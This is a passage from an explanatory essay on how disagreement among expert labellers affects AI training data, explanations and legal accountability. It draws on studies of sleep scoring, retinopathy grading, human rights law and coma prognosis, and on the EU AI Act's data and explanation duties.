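Neither clinician knew whether the patient had a breathing tube, and the agreed label, D, doesn't convey that uncertainty to a model or a later reader. The pair also didn't write a rule that could settle similar cases, such as reserving E for patients on circulatory drugs. The researchers could have checked whether the clinicians had really changed their minds by giving each of them similar records to label alone a few weeks later. If P05 had gone back to C, that would have suggested the D was a concession.

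### What 36 sleep technologists could not settle

Schaekermann and colleagues used what they learned from the meetings to design a much larger online study. They divided 36 sleep technologists into 12 panels of three and gave each panel one patient's overnight recording. The technologists first scored every epoch alone. They then reviewed the disputed epochs one person at a time, under pseudonyms. For each epoch, the reviewer had to choose a stage, cite at least one of 36 rules based on the scoring manual, and indicate how far the evidence met that rule's conditions.

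The panels initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 epochs (44%). They resolved 2,876 of these disagreements (63%) and left 1,667 unresolved. Unanimous agreement rose from 56% to 84% of all epochs.

Another round might have settled more of the disputes, because each technologist had only one turn in the three rounds. The first reviewer saw the other two scorers' choices but not their reasons, and had no chance to respond after those scorers explained them.

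The researchers also examined which circumstances were associated with failure to agree. The table converts some of their results into odds. A number above 1 means a dispute was more likely to remain unresolved.

| Circumstance | Odds of remaining unresolved |
|---|---|
| Only some panel members cited slow brain waves | × 167 |
| Only some cited low-amplitude, mixed-frequency waves | × 8.7 |
| The patient had Parkinson's disease (compared with healthy patients) | × 2.5 |
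| Members used different signal filters | × 2.3 |
| Members had different levels of experience | × 1.8 |
| Only some cited a major body movement | × 0.06 |

Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that disagreement about specific features of the signal best explains why disputes persist. This is plausible, since a body movement is easy to see once a colleague points it out, while slow waves are harder to judge. But the very large figure for slow waves is partly circular. Slow waves are the defining sign of deep sleep (N3), so someone who chooses N3 will normally cite them and someone who chooses N2 often won't. Much of the difference in what people cite therefore results from their disagreement about the stage.

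The figures for disease and experience are also uncertain. Each patient had only one panel, and only three patients had Parkinson's, so those three panels may simply have been less inclined to agree.

Adjudication also changed the share of sleep time scored as REM, which doctors use, for example, when they assess treatment for sleep apnoea. The share fell overall, with the change in individual recordings ranging from −7.5 to +1.4 percentage points. The study had no independent measure of the true sleep stages, so it can't show whether the new figures were more accurate. The technologists trusted the adjudicated results more than their own first attempts, but one said that "truly subjective cases" should be recognised as such.

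### Eye scans and adjudicated reference labels

An earlier study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), shows more clearly what experts can discover through discussion. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, on a five-step scale. They then discussed every disagreement until all three agreed.

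The consensus grade differed from the specialists' earlier majority vote on 113 of 1,813 images. It was higher in 97 cases and lower in 16. The consensus put 210 images at moderate disease or worse. The vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), including 22 that it had graded as showing no retinopathy.

The team also compared the consensus with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and found 193 differences. A retina specialist attributed 36% of them to missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and another 20% to artefacts mistaken for disease, such as dust on the lens. Many of these corrections were probably right, because anyone can check for a bulge once a colleague has pointed to it. If two of three graders overlook it, a majority vote will miss it too. But the study had no outside test of the consensus, so the 11.9% measures only how often discussion changed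 the specialists' collective answer.

Other disputes arose because the specialists defined the boundaries between grades differently. Many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise wording. They also disagreed about how close fatty deposits must be to the centre of vision before a patient needs a referral for macular oedema (swelling of the central retina). Some used a limit of two disc diameters (widths of the optic nerve head), but the protocol specified one.

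The group settled on one diameter for the test images, but used two for a separate set that guided the model's development. An eye with deposits only between one and two diameters from the centre would therefore need referral in one set but not the other, even though the specialists reached full consensus on both. A consensus label can thus still be arbitrary if it depends on a convention the group could have set differently.

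Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 3,737 development images, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used them to choose the model's settings. They credit this set with substantially improving the model. But they also enlarged the training set, used sharper images and changed the network, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the adjudicated labels.

The benefit for testing is clearer. Krause and colleagues measured how often the model ranked an image with at least mild disease above a healthy one. With sharper images, this score rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but by less than 1% when measured against the majority vote. Finding tiny lesions does not raise a model's score if the reference labels missed them.

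### Does discussion make experts conform?

The study of three psychiatrists raised the objection that a long discussion may measure how well a group conforms. The in-person sleep sessions support this concern, and anonymity may not fully remove it. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright review social psychology research and argue that Delphi panels still face pressure towards consensus. For example, a panellist's confidence may reflect status more than expertise. In the online sleep study, the last reviewer could end a dispute by joining two colleagues who already agreed.

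Greater agreement after discussion does not prove conformity, however. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), people estimated quantities such as the share of US deaths due to heart attacks. Some then discussed the questions online and made new estimates independently. Discussion increased both agreement and accuracy. But these questions had known answers, and participants could finish without agreeing, whereas a tired member of a panel that must reach unanimity has a reason to give in.

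When nobody knows the true answer, researchers can compare panels. If dominant individuals determined the results, separate panels should often reach different answers on the same cases. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three specialists, one in person and four online, adjudicate the same 499 images. The online panels' grades agreed with the in-person panel's, with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. Panels that used a rubric of specific visual features needed fewer rounds to agree.

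This is strong evidence that the choice of panel matters little for grading retinopathy. It is weaker evidence for other tasks, because retina specialists already agree fairly well on these images. In Krause and colleagues' study, each specialist's original grades matched the final consensus with kappas of 0.80 to 0.91. Neither the sleep study nor IS-DELPHI had a second group settle the same disputes, so some of their agreements may be due to conformity.

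Teams can reduce the risk with little effort by keeping the original labels, hiding names and seniority, and letting a discussion end without agreement. Asking each expert for a private label afterwards would also show whether the agreement lasts.

### Which disputes to settle

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, distinguished *ambiguity*, when individuals are unsure of their own answers, from *disagreement* between individuals, and tested whether the two need different remedies. Online workers rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of comments. Extra context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% and 25.7% in the two tasks, measured on the most ambiguous tenth of items. Guidelines developed through discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2% on the most disputed tenth.

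Giving everyone more context on every item increased disagreement slightly, by 2.06% and 3.54%. In a simulation, choosing the remedy for each item reduced both problems among the most uncertain items, but the improvement across all items was not statistically significant. The raters weren't experts either, so these results only modestly support a targeted approach. The expert studies also support it, because the experts' disputes had different causes and needed different remedies.

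| Cause | Typical sign | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or overlooked evidence | An expert withdraws the label after a second look | Correct the label | A missed microaneurysm |
| Missing information | Experts can name a fact that would change their answer | Return the case for more information | Whether the patient has a breathing tube |
| Unclear definition | The same dispute returns in many cases | Rewrite the guideline and relabel affected cases | One disc diameter or two |
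| Different standards | Experts agree on the facts and the wording but keep their labels | Record the case as contested | Whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI |

It makes sense to look for careless errors and missing information first. Chen and Zhang cite earlier work in which discussion failed because the context was missing or ambiguous. If the information no longer exists, the label should indicate that. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on cancer treatment, includes "Insufficient Information" among its four possible labels.

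The last two rows can be hard to tell apart, since a guideline can end any dispute by imposing an answer. One test is whether the experts care which version is chosen. If they only need a common convention, the team can pick one. If some believe the new wording would harm patients, the choice is a matter of policy, and the people responsible for the system should make it openly and record the opposing view.

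Recording a case as contested means keeping each expert's label and reasons. *OpenMTB-Audit* did this when two oncologists reviewed 50 cases, including 30 drawn from those on which the tested AI systems disagreed. The researchers deliberately left the oncologists' disagreements unresolved. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, kept 36 questions that fitted more than one category and flagged them. For sleep epochs, the record can give the probability of each sleep stage, as Bakker and colleagues do.

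Goldfarb and colleagues refer deep disagreements between reasonable experts to a larger group, and take a majority vote if that group can't agree. This produces a usable label, but the team should store the vote split with it. Otherwise, a developer who later tests a model on the dataset will count the minority's answer as a mistake.

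## Explaining a system trained on experts who disagree

A patient may ask why a system advised against a referral. The question can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of answer. In the four-lesion example, the model trained on expert A's labels would not refer a patient with a 2.3 cm lesion, but the model trained on expert B's labels would.

| What the patient may want to know | Answer in the example | Who or what can supply it |
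|---|---|---|
| Which features moved the model? | The lesion is narrower than 2.5 cm | The trained model |
| Why did the labels reward those features? | A considers a 2 cm lesion too small to refer | Expert A |
| Why did the developer use A's labels? | A happened to be available | The developer |

The usual explanation methods address only the question about features. *Feature attribution* starts from a reference score, often the model's average, and divides the difference between that score and the patient's score among the features. The model trained on A's labels has an average score of 0.50 on the training cases, and the lesion's width lowers the patient's score by 0.08, to 0.42. The model trained on B's labels has an average of 0.75, and the width lowers the score by 0.06, to 0.69. The two attributions look almost the same, although the models give opposite answers. The different averages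 account for 0.25 of the 0.27 points between the two scores, but the method takes each average as a starting point and doesn't explain it.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the output. A's model would have referred the patient if the lesion had been at least 2.5 cm wide. B's model refers the patient, but would not have if the lesion had been narrower than 1.67 cm. Each statement is true of its model, but the patient can't learn from either one that the experts disagreed.

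According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), explanations that highlight features are popular because they place no limit on how complex a model can be, because firms can generate them automatically, and because they appear to satisfy legal requirements in the United States and Europe. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) distinguishes explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a single decision. Both kinds describe the finished system, so a developer could provide both without mentioning who labelled the data.

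### Labels don't reveal the reasons behind them

A developer can't always work out experts' reasons from their labels, however many labels there are. Suppose one doctor refers patients whenever she thinks the chance of cancer is above 20%, and another does so only above 50%. If the second doctor's estimates are higher, and pass 50% on exactly the scans where the first doctor's pass 20%, the two give every scan the same label. Models trained on their labels would be identical, even though the first doctor refers borderline patients out of caution and the second refers them because she thinks they probably have cancer.

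*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) puts the general point in a formula:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here o is everything the dataset records, such as the scans and labels, and z is something it doesn't record, such as the doctor's reason. The records determine p(o), but q, which links the records to the hidden reason, is an assumption. Without further restrictions on q, different assumptions fit the same records equally well, and neither more records of the same kind nor a model's accuracy can show which one is right. A different kind of record would help. If the developer had asked each doctor for a percentage as well as a label, the difference between the doctors would have been obvious.

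### When the majority's reasons contradict its label

Collecting reasons creates a new problem if the developer then combines them by vote. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. Three lawyers labelling the case for an AI system could split in the same way as the three judges in the example:

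| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each lawyer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A system trained on the majority label would learn "not liable". If its developer compiled an explanation from the majority's findings, the explanation would be that there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. None of the three lawyers gave this combination of answers, just as no psychiatrist's view matched the averaged ratings.

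This is the *discursive dilemma*, and it can occur even when everyone agrees on the label. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each thinks the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. If each employee rejects a different condition, every condition has a two-to-one majority in its favour, yet all three vote against the sacrifice.

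The contradiction isn't especially rare. With three experts and two conditions, it arises only when one expert accepts both conditions, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second. If each expert accepts each condition with probability p, independently of everything else, the chance of this is

6 × p² × p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = 6p⁴(1 − p)²

The 6 is the number of ways to assign the three positions to the three experts. The result is 9% when p is 0.5, 13% when p is two-thirds, and 4% when p is 0.9. A larger panel can be more likely to contradict itself. If 60% of a profession would accept each condition, again independently, only 36% would accept both, so a very large panel would almost always contradict itself.

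### What List and Pettit proved

A different voting rule doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can satisfy all of the following requirements when a group judges two propositions and their conjunction ("both are true"):

- *Universal domain.* The procedure works for every possible combination of the experts' views, provided each expert is consistent, answers every question and accepts whatever follows from those answers.
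- *Anonymity.* It doesn't matter which expert holds which view.
- *Systematicity.* The group's answer to each question depends only on the experts' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- *Rational results.* The group's answers meet the same standards of consistency and completeness as each expert's.

The example of the three lawyers shows why, at least for a panel of three. Two of them accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "these are not both true". Under anonymity and systematicity, a procedure can consider only the number of votes for each statement, so it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. So is rejecting all three, because rejecting the third statement implies that there was a valid contract, which rejecting the first denies.

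A developer who wants both a label and reasons therefore has to give up one of the requirements. The options resemble methods from earlier sections.

| Procedure | What the developer gives up | Result for the three lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conditions and derive the label | Treating every question in the same way | Liable |
| Vote on the label only | An answer on the conditions | Not liable, with no agreed reasons |
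| Let a senior expert decide | Counting all experts equally | That expert's label and reasons |
| Discuss until the views are compatible | Handling every combination of views | Depends on the discussion |

Each of these methods is defensible, but the first two produce opposite labels from the same expert opinions. An output can therefore depend on how the developer combined the experts' views as well as on who the experts were.

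List and Pettit also note that plain majority voting produces consistent answers if an odd number of experts can line up so that, on every question, all who say yes stand on one side of all who say no. Experts who differ only in general strictness can always line up this way. So the dilemma arises only with something like pattern noise, where experts are strict about different things, as lawyers 1 and 2 are.

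The theorem doesn't show that a trained model will contradict itself or be inaccurate. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, notes that majority voting carries no risk of inconsistency when the group answers a single yes-or-no question. The same is true of a model trained only on final labels, because it gives one answer and no reasons. The theorem is relevant when a developer also collects experts' views on the conditions, for example as rubric criteria, and combines each set of views separately.

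The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no judgements. A model could instead output the share of lawyers who found a valid contract (67%), a breach (67%) and both (33%). These figures are consistent, but the contradiction returns if the developer uses a 50% cut-off to turn each one into a yes or no.

### Lawyers who rely on different facts

*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023) measured how far two specialists in human rights law agreed on the grounds for an outcome. The lawyers read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that an applicant relied on, they predicted whether the Court had found a violation and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs. Cohen's kappa for the highlighted words averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

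The average case had 2,764 words, of which one lawyer highlighted 485 and the other 373. For selections of those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means that both lawyers highlighted roughly 150 of the same words. The difference in selection length explains little of the disagreement, because kappa would have been about 0.85 if the shorter selection had fallen entirely within the longer one.

The study also compared pairs on which the lawyers predicted the same outcome with pairs on which they predicted different ones. Average kappa was 0.34 for one group and 0.23 for the other, but Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which group. Both figures are low, so even lawyers who predicted the same outcome often relied on different passages.

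Some of this disagreement came from the task rather than the law. Article 6, on the right to a fair trial, has many parts, and the lawyers weren't told which part the applicant relied on. Kappa averaged 0.15 for Article 6 and 0.26 for the other articles. More precise instructions might therefore have raised agreement. But highlighting can also hide disagreement, since two lawyers may mark the same sentence for different reasons. Xu and colleagues suggest asking experts to write out their reasons instead.

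Lawyers may also need to work out what counts as a good reason. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) describes guidelines for judging whether highlighted facts support a finding that a state violated someone's rights. Four legal experts labelled pilot cases independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. This took four rounds and twelve cases, partly because they had to define more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion.

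### Explanations that change with the model

Even the question about features can have several answers. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on equally good models that behave differently. Studies often found that explanations of such models conflicted over which features mattered. Advice based on one model also often failed on another, a serious problem for applicants if the company updates its model before they reapply.

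Suppose a loan applicant earns $30,000 and owes $10,000. One model approves applicants whose income minus debt is at least $25,000. An equally accurate model approves applicants whose income minus twice their debt is at least $20,000.

| Change | First model (needs $25,000) | Second model (needs $20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000: reject | $10,000: reject |
| Earn $5,000 more | $25,000: approve | $15,000: reject |
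| Repay $5,000 of debt | $25,000: approve | $20,000: approve |

Both models reject the applicant, so comparing their outputs would reveal no conflict. But an applicant who follows advice based on the first model and earns $5,000 more will still be rejected if the lender has switched to the second. Repaying debt would lead to approval under both models, so a lender could test its advice on several models and offer only what works on all of them.

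Another remedy is to combine models into ensembles, which predict jointly. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that explanations from different ensembles agreed more closely than explanations from single models. However, if all the models in an ensemble learned from one expert's labels, a consistent explanation still reflects only that expert's labels.

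Changing the labels can also change the explanation, as it did in the intensive-care models that relied on different measurements. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) found a similar effect in Pennsylvania court records. When a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court voluntarily. The study handled these cases in five ways, which included assuming that the defendants would have appeared, assuming that they would not, and leaving the cases out.

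Nine features were among the 15 most important under all five methods, and twelve others were among them under three methods or fewer. The type of lawyer and the main offence were always in the top three. The models predicted poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.1 between predictions and outcomes even for defendants whose behaviour was known. Their explanations may therefore be less stable than those of a model that predicts well.

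*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) shows how much can depend on how a developer uses the same experts' answers. The study looked at patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody learns whether recovery was possible. An international panel of 38 specialists therefore estimated these patients' chances of recovery, and the study used three specialists' ratings for each patient. The team trained ten models, six of which used the panel's ratings in different ways.

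All ten models did almost equally well on patients whose outcomes were known, scoring between 0.921 and 0.927 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But their predictions differed greatly for patients who had died after doctors withdrew life support. Clinicians often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for continuing treatment. The table shows how many of these patients had a predicted chance at or below that threshold.

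| How the model used the three ratings | Patients with a predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Took the most optimistic rating | 0.6% |
| Took the average | 6.9% |
| Used only cases where all three put the chance at 1% or less | 43.9% |

A feature attribution could describe each of these models accurately. But a family wouldn't learn from it that the prediction depended on a rule for combining ratings, or that no test on patients with known outcomes had shown one rule to be better than another.

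### What an adequate explanation would add

Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers report how they constructed the labels, why they chose that method, what it assumes and which choices were arbitrary. In their own study, for example, specialists chose from seven probability ranges, and the team arbitrarily converted each range to its upper limit, so a "moderate chance" of 10 to 25% became 25%. They also suggest that systems could show how experts judged similar cases, whether those experts agreed, and how much a prediction depends on arbitrary choices.

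For the patient with the 2.3 cm lesion, a fuller explanation might contain four things:

- *The features.* The model advised against referral because the lesion is narrower than 2.5 cm.
- *The spread of expert answers.* The two experts agreed on three of the four training cases. They disagreed about the 2 cm lesion, which is the closest to this patient's.
- *The recorded reasons.* Expert A wrote, say, that lesions of this size rarely grow, and expert B that a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.
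- *The effect of changing experts.* A model trained on B's labels would refer the patient.

With this information, the patient could see that a second opinion might be worthwhile. The reasons would also show that the experts weighed different things, so another scan might not settle their disagreement.

The experts' reasons can't replace the explanation of the features, because a model may reproduce an expert's labels without using the expert's reasons. If A rejected the 2 cm lesion for its smooth edges but the model received no information about edges, the explanation should make clear that the model didn't use them. Otherwise, the patient might assume someone had checked the edges of the 2.3 cm lesion too.

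These additions cost money and require further choices. The developer has to keep every expert's labels and reasons, and train extra models to test the effect of changing experts. Someone also has to decide which cases count as similar. Detailed explanations can also reveal more than a company wants to disclose. *The Hidden Assumptions* warns that giving people more explanations, or letting them explore the effects of particular changes, eventually risks exposing the whole model.

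The recorded reasons would also help people challenge a decision, by giving them something more specific to dispute than a label. Steging and Zbiegień point out that defendants can't readily challenge a label that a developer has filled in for a detained person, because they can't prove what would have happened after release.

### Are human experts' explanations any better?

Defenders of these systems may reply that doctors and lawyers don't explain themselves reliably either, and the evidence partly supports them. The two human rights lawyers agreed only weakly on which facts mattered, and the intensive-care physicians sometimes contradicted rules they had approved.

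Xu and colleagues also compared the lawyers' highlights on the same cases with the words that most influenced six models trained to predict the Court's decisions. The models agreed with the lawyers less than the lawyers agreed with each other, with an average kappa of about 0.12 for one lawyer and 0.09 for the other, compared with 0.24 between the lawyers. Models that also received the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better, but their agreement with the lawyers barely improved. The comparison somewhat favours the lawyers, because they marked whole passages while the method used on the models scored individual words.

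Namazov and colleagues tested whether explanations of a model's predictions were useful to a lawyer. One legal expert selected passages from ten cases, knowing that the Court had found a violation in each. Two automatic methods extracted the text that most influenced those predictions. A second expert saw only the extracts and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. One method's extracts failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and the other's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The second expert found the first expert's passages far more sufficient.

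The method that failed in seven cases had done well on an automatic test of how much confidence a model keeps when it is given only the extracted text. It scored 0.61, compared with 0.25 for randomly chosen text. An extract can therefore reflect what influences a model's output and still mean little to a lawyer. Ten cases and one judge are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference in readability was clear.

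Neither study shows that the lawyers' explanations described more accurately how they decided. A lawyer may reach a conclusion on a hunch and then find good passages to support it. Researchers can remove a sentence from a case and run a model again to see whether its answer changes, but a lawyer who has read the sentence can't simply forget it. A model's explanation of which features mattered can therefore be easier to check than a person's.

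People are better than AI systems at explaining why a feature should matter at all. The psychiatrists could explain in interviews why they disagreed about disclaimers, and the intensive-care clinicians could answer a colleague's questions about a disputed label. A single expert's label and reasons also come from the same person, so they can't conflict the way a panel's majority votes can. The experts who label training data can usually give reasons too, but the system's users will never see them unless the developer asks for them and keeps them.

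## Defending such a system in law

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and the applicant learns that a model trained on other experts' labels would have approved it. Neither European nor American law has a general rule against relying on one qualified expert instead of another, so this discovery alone doesn't give the applicant a legal claim. The applicant has to show that the bank owed and breached a particular duty, such as a duty to explain the decision. To defend itself, the bank needs evidence that it met that duty.

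### When an arbitrary decision is a wrong

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They consider three meanings of "arbitrary", which are that a decision was unpredictable, that no rule constrained it, or that it was unreasonable. Algorithms follow rules, so their decisions are rarely arbitrary in the second sense. Unpredictability matters mainly when an employer has announced its criteria and applicants have relied on them, and then the wrong is closer to a broken promise.

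That leaves unreasonableness, which Creel and Hellman interpret as using a method that serves the decision-maker's aims badly. A lender that wants profit but uses a tool that turns away good borrowers is arbitrary in this sense. But they think decision-makers have no duty to pursue their own aims efficiently. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but the rejected applicants had no right to a sensible method.

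One mistaken rejection doesn't show that a tool is arbitrary, because every tool makes mistakes. The applicant would have to show that the lender could have chosen a tool that does better over many cases. Creel and Hellman also reject the argument that a tool must treat like cases alike. Two applicants are alike only in relation to some purpose, so this complaint also amounts to saying that the tool serves its purpose badly.

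An arbitrary decision can still be wrong for other reasons:

- The operator promised to use certain criteria and used others.
- The decision depends on race, sex or another improper ground, which is wrong even if it is profitable.
- The operator owes a duty to the person or the public, and the decision breaches it.
- The same error shuts a person out of many opportunities at once.

Creel and Hellman are mainly concerned with scale. A borrower rejected under one lender's odd criterion loses one loan, but if most lenders use the same tool, the borrower may be unable to get a loan anywhere. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification. An arbitrary tool has none, and even a tool that serves the lenders well may not have a sufficient justification. Creel and Hellman therefore propose making the tools less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, instead of making each one less arbitrary.

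Competing products can make the same errors if their developers train on the same data. Expert labels are expensive, so developers have a strong reason to reuse public collections. For example, two companies that train on the single-expert labels of the Sleep-EDF recordings may sell products that both reproduce that expert's labeling habits.

The argument gives private lenders and employers a good moral defence against the complaint that another expert would have said yes. A bank may be pursuing profit sensibly whether it follows a cautious underwriter or a bold one. The defence is much weaker for a hospital, which owes its patients reasonable care, or for a public authority, which must act for public reasons.

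Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, even if other doctors disagree. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. Both cases concerned doctors' own conduct rather than labels, but by analogy a hospital might defend a system trained on a minority standard by showing that responsible doctors hold that standard for good reasons. Its defence would be weaker if it didn't know which standard the labels reflected.

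### What the AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems. These systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The company that develops a system is its *provider*, and the bank or hospital that uses it is its *deployer*.

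*Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers training, validation and test data. Providers must have suitable practices for labelling the data and stating their assumptions about what the data measure. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors".

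Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including where the data came from, how it was labelled, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may supply this information in a simplified form.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) note that the Commission wants technical standards to interpret accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for.

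None of these provisions specifies how many experts must label a case, how far they must agree, or how to treat a dissenting label, but a challenger could still use them. If twelve sleep experts split among three stages and the dataset records only N2, the label measures the most common opinion, not an undisputed fact about the patient. The challenger could argue that a provider that doesn't disclose this has failed to state what the data measure. A provider that documented the vote and explained why it used one would have a good answer.

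The words "free of errors" clearly cover slips, such as marking a vein as an artery. The Act doesn't specify whether they also cover a careful expert's minority opinion. Treating every minority label as an error would be hard to defend, since the experts may be applying different standards. The Act also requires error-free data only "to the best extent possible", so a provider doesn't have to produce perfect labels.

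The accuracy requirement raises the question of whose labels count as correct. Two small panels often label a contested case differently, so a claim of 95% accuracy means little on such cases unless the provider says who labelled the test set and how often those labellers agreed.

For systems that apply written rules without training, Article 10 applies only to the test data, so it doesn't regulate how experts agreed on the rules. The duty to document design choices and their rationale still applies, and could cover a decision to let one physician write the first draft.

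### When the duties apply

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Articles 10, 11 and 15 for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10, 11 and 15 for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
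| Compliance of existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that. A private bank could therefore use an old credit-scoring system for years without having to document its labels under the Act. The Commission may limit some duties for medical devices and other regulated products where the laws for those products give equivalent protection.

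It is unclear whether people can already rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86. The postponement doesn't mention the article, so it has applied since August 2026. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't fully apply until December 2027 or later. A deployer could argue that the right has no practical effect before then, or that the exemption for older systems also applies to this right. A person seeking an explanation could reply that lawmakers postponed the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers, but not this right.

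### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the system's use is listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). A patient whose scan was read by an AI system regulated only as a medical device would therefore have no claim under Article 86.

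The duty to explain a decision falls on the deployer, but the provider usually has the labelling records. A bank that buys a credit model may not know who labelled its training data. The bank would need a contract that gives it access to those records before a customer asks for an explanation.

An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the AI Act's right to an explanation matters only where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives no such right. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer makes a real decision after seeing a score, the decision is not solely automated, and the AI Act may provide the right to an explanation instead.

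The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this GDPR right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer asked the company that ran the check how it had reached its result.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the company claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the competing interests.

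The Court considered secrecy and incomprehensible explanations, but not disagreement among labellers. An operator could probably follow the Court's suggestion by giving a counterfactual explanation, which can be accurate without revealing that the experts disagreed.

A challenger could rely on the Court's reasoning that the right exists to help people contest automated decisions. People can't dispute the choice of experts if they don't know that it mattered. But the right concerns how the operator used the person's own data, and labels on other people's cases are at least one step removed from that. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues for reading Article 86 in a similar way, so that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

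### A proposal to measure conflict for each person

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that providers use predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that give different answers, to measure how well a system performs for each individual. The provider would train many models, keep those with similar accuracy, and let the deployer run them all on a new case. The *conflict ratio* is the share of models that give the less common answer:

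conflict ratio = min(n₀, n₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of models that answer no and yes. If 120 of 200 models approve a loan and 80 refuse it, the ratio is 0.4. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. A second measure, *δ-ambiguity*, is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a threshold δ. Deployers would send high-conflict cases to a human.

The legal argument starts from Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which requires documentation of accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that providers must report performance for individuals, but they omit "or groups of persons" when they quote the provision. The full phrase could allow a provider to report accuracy only for groups, such as women, older people or patients at a particular hospital. The duty to tell deployers about performance for specific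 persons also applies only "when appropriate". The proposal is therefore one possible way to comply with the Act, as parts of the paper acknowledge, but the Act probably doesn't require it.

The technical results are more convincing. In a simulation where half of the cases had no predictable answer, training models on one fixed dataset left much of the conflict undetected, while training 200 models on random resamples of the data revealed most of it. On the COMPAS data, 500 models revealed some conflict for 48% of people, close to the 52% found by a method that listed more than two million models.

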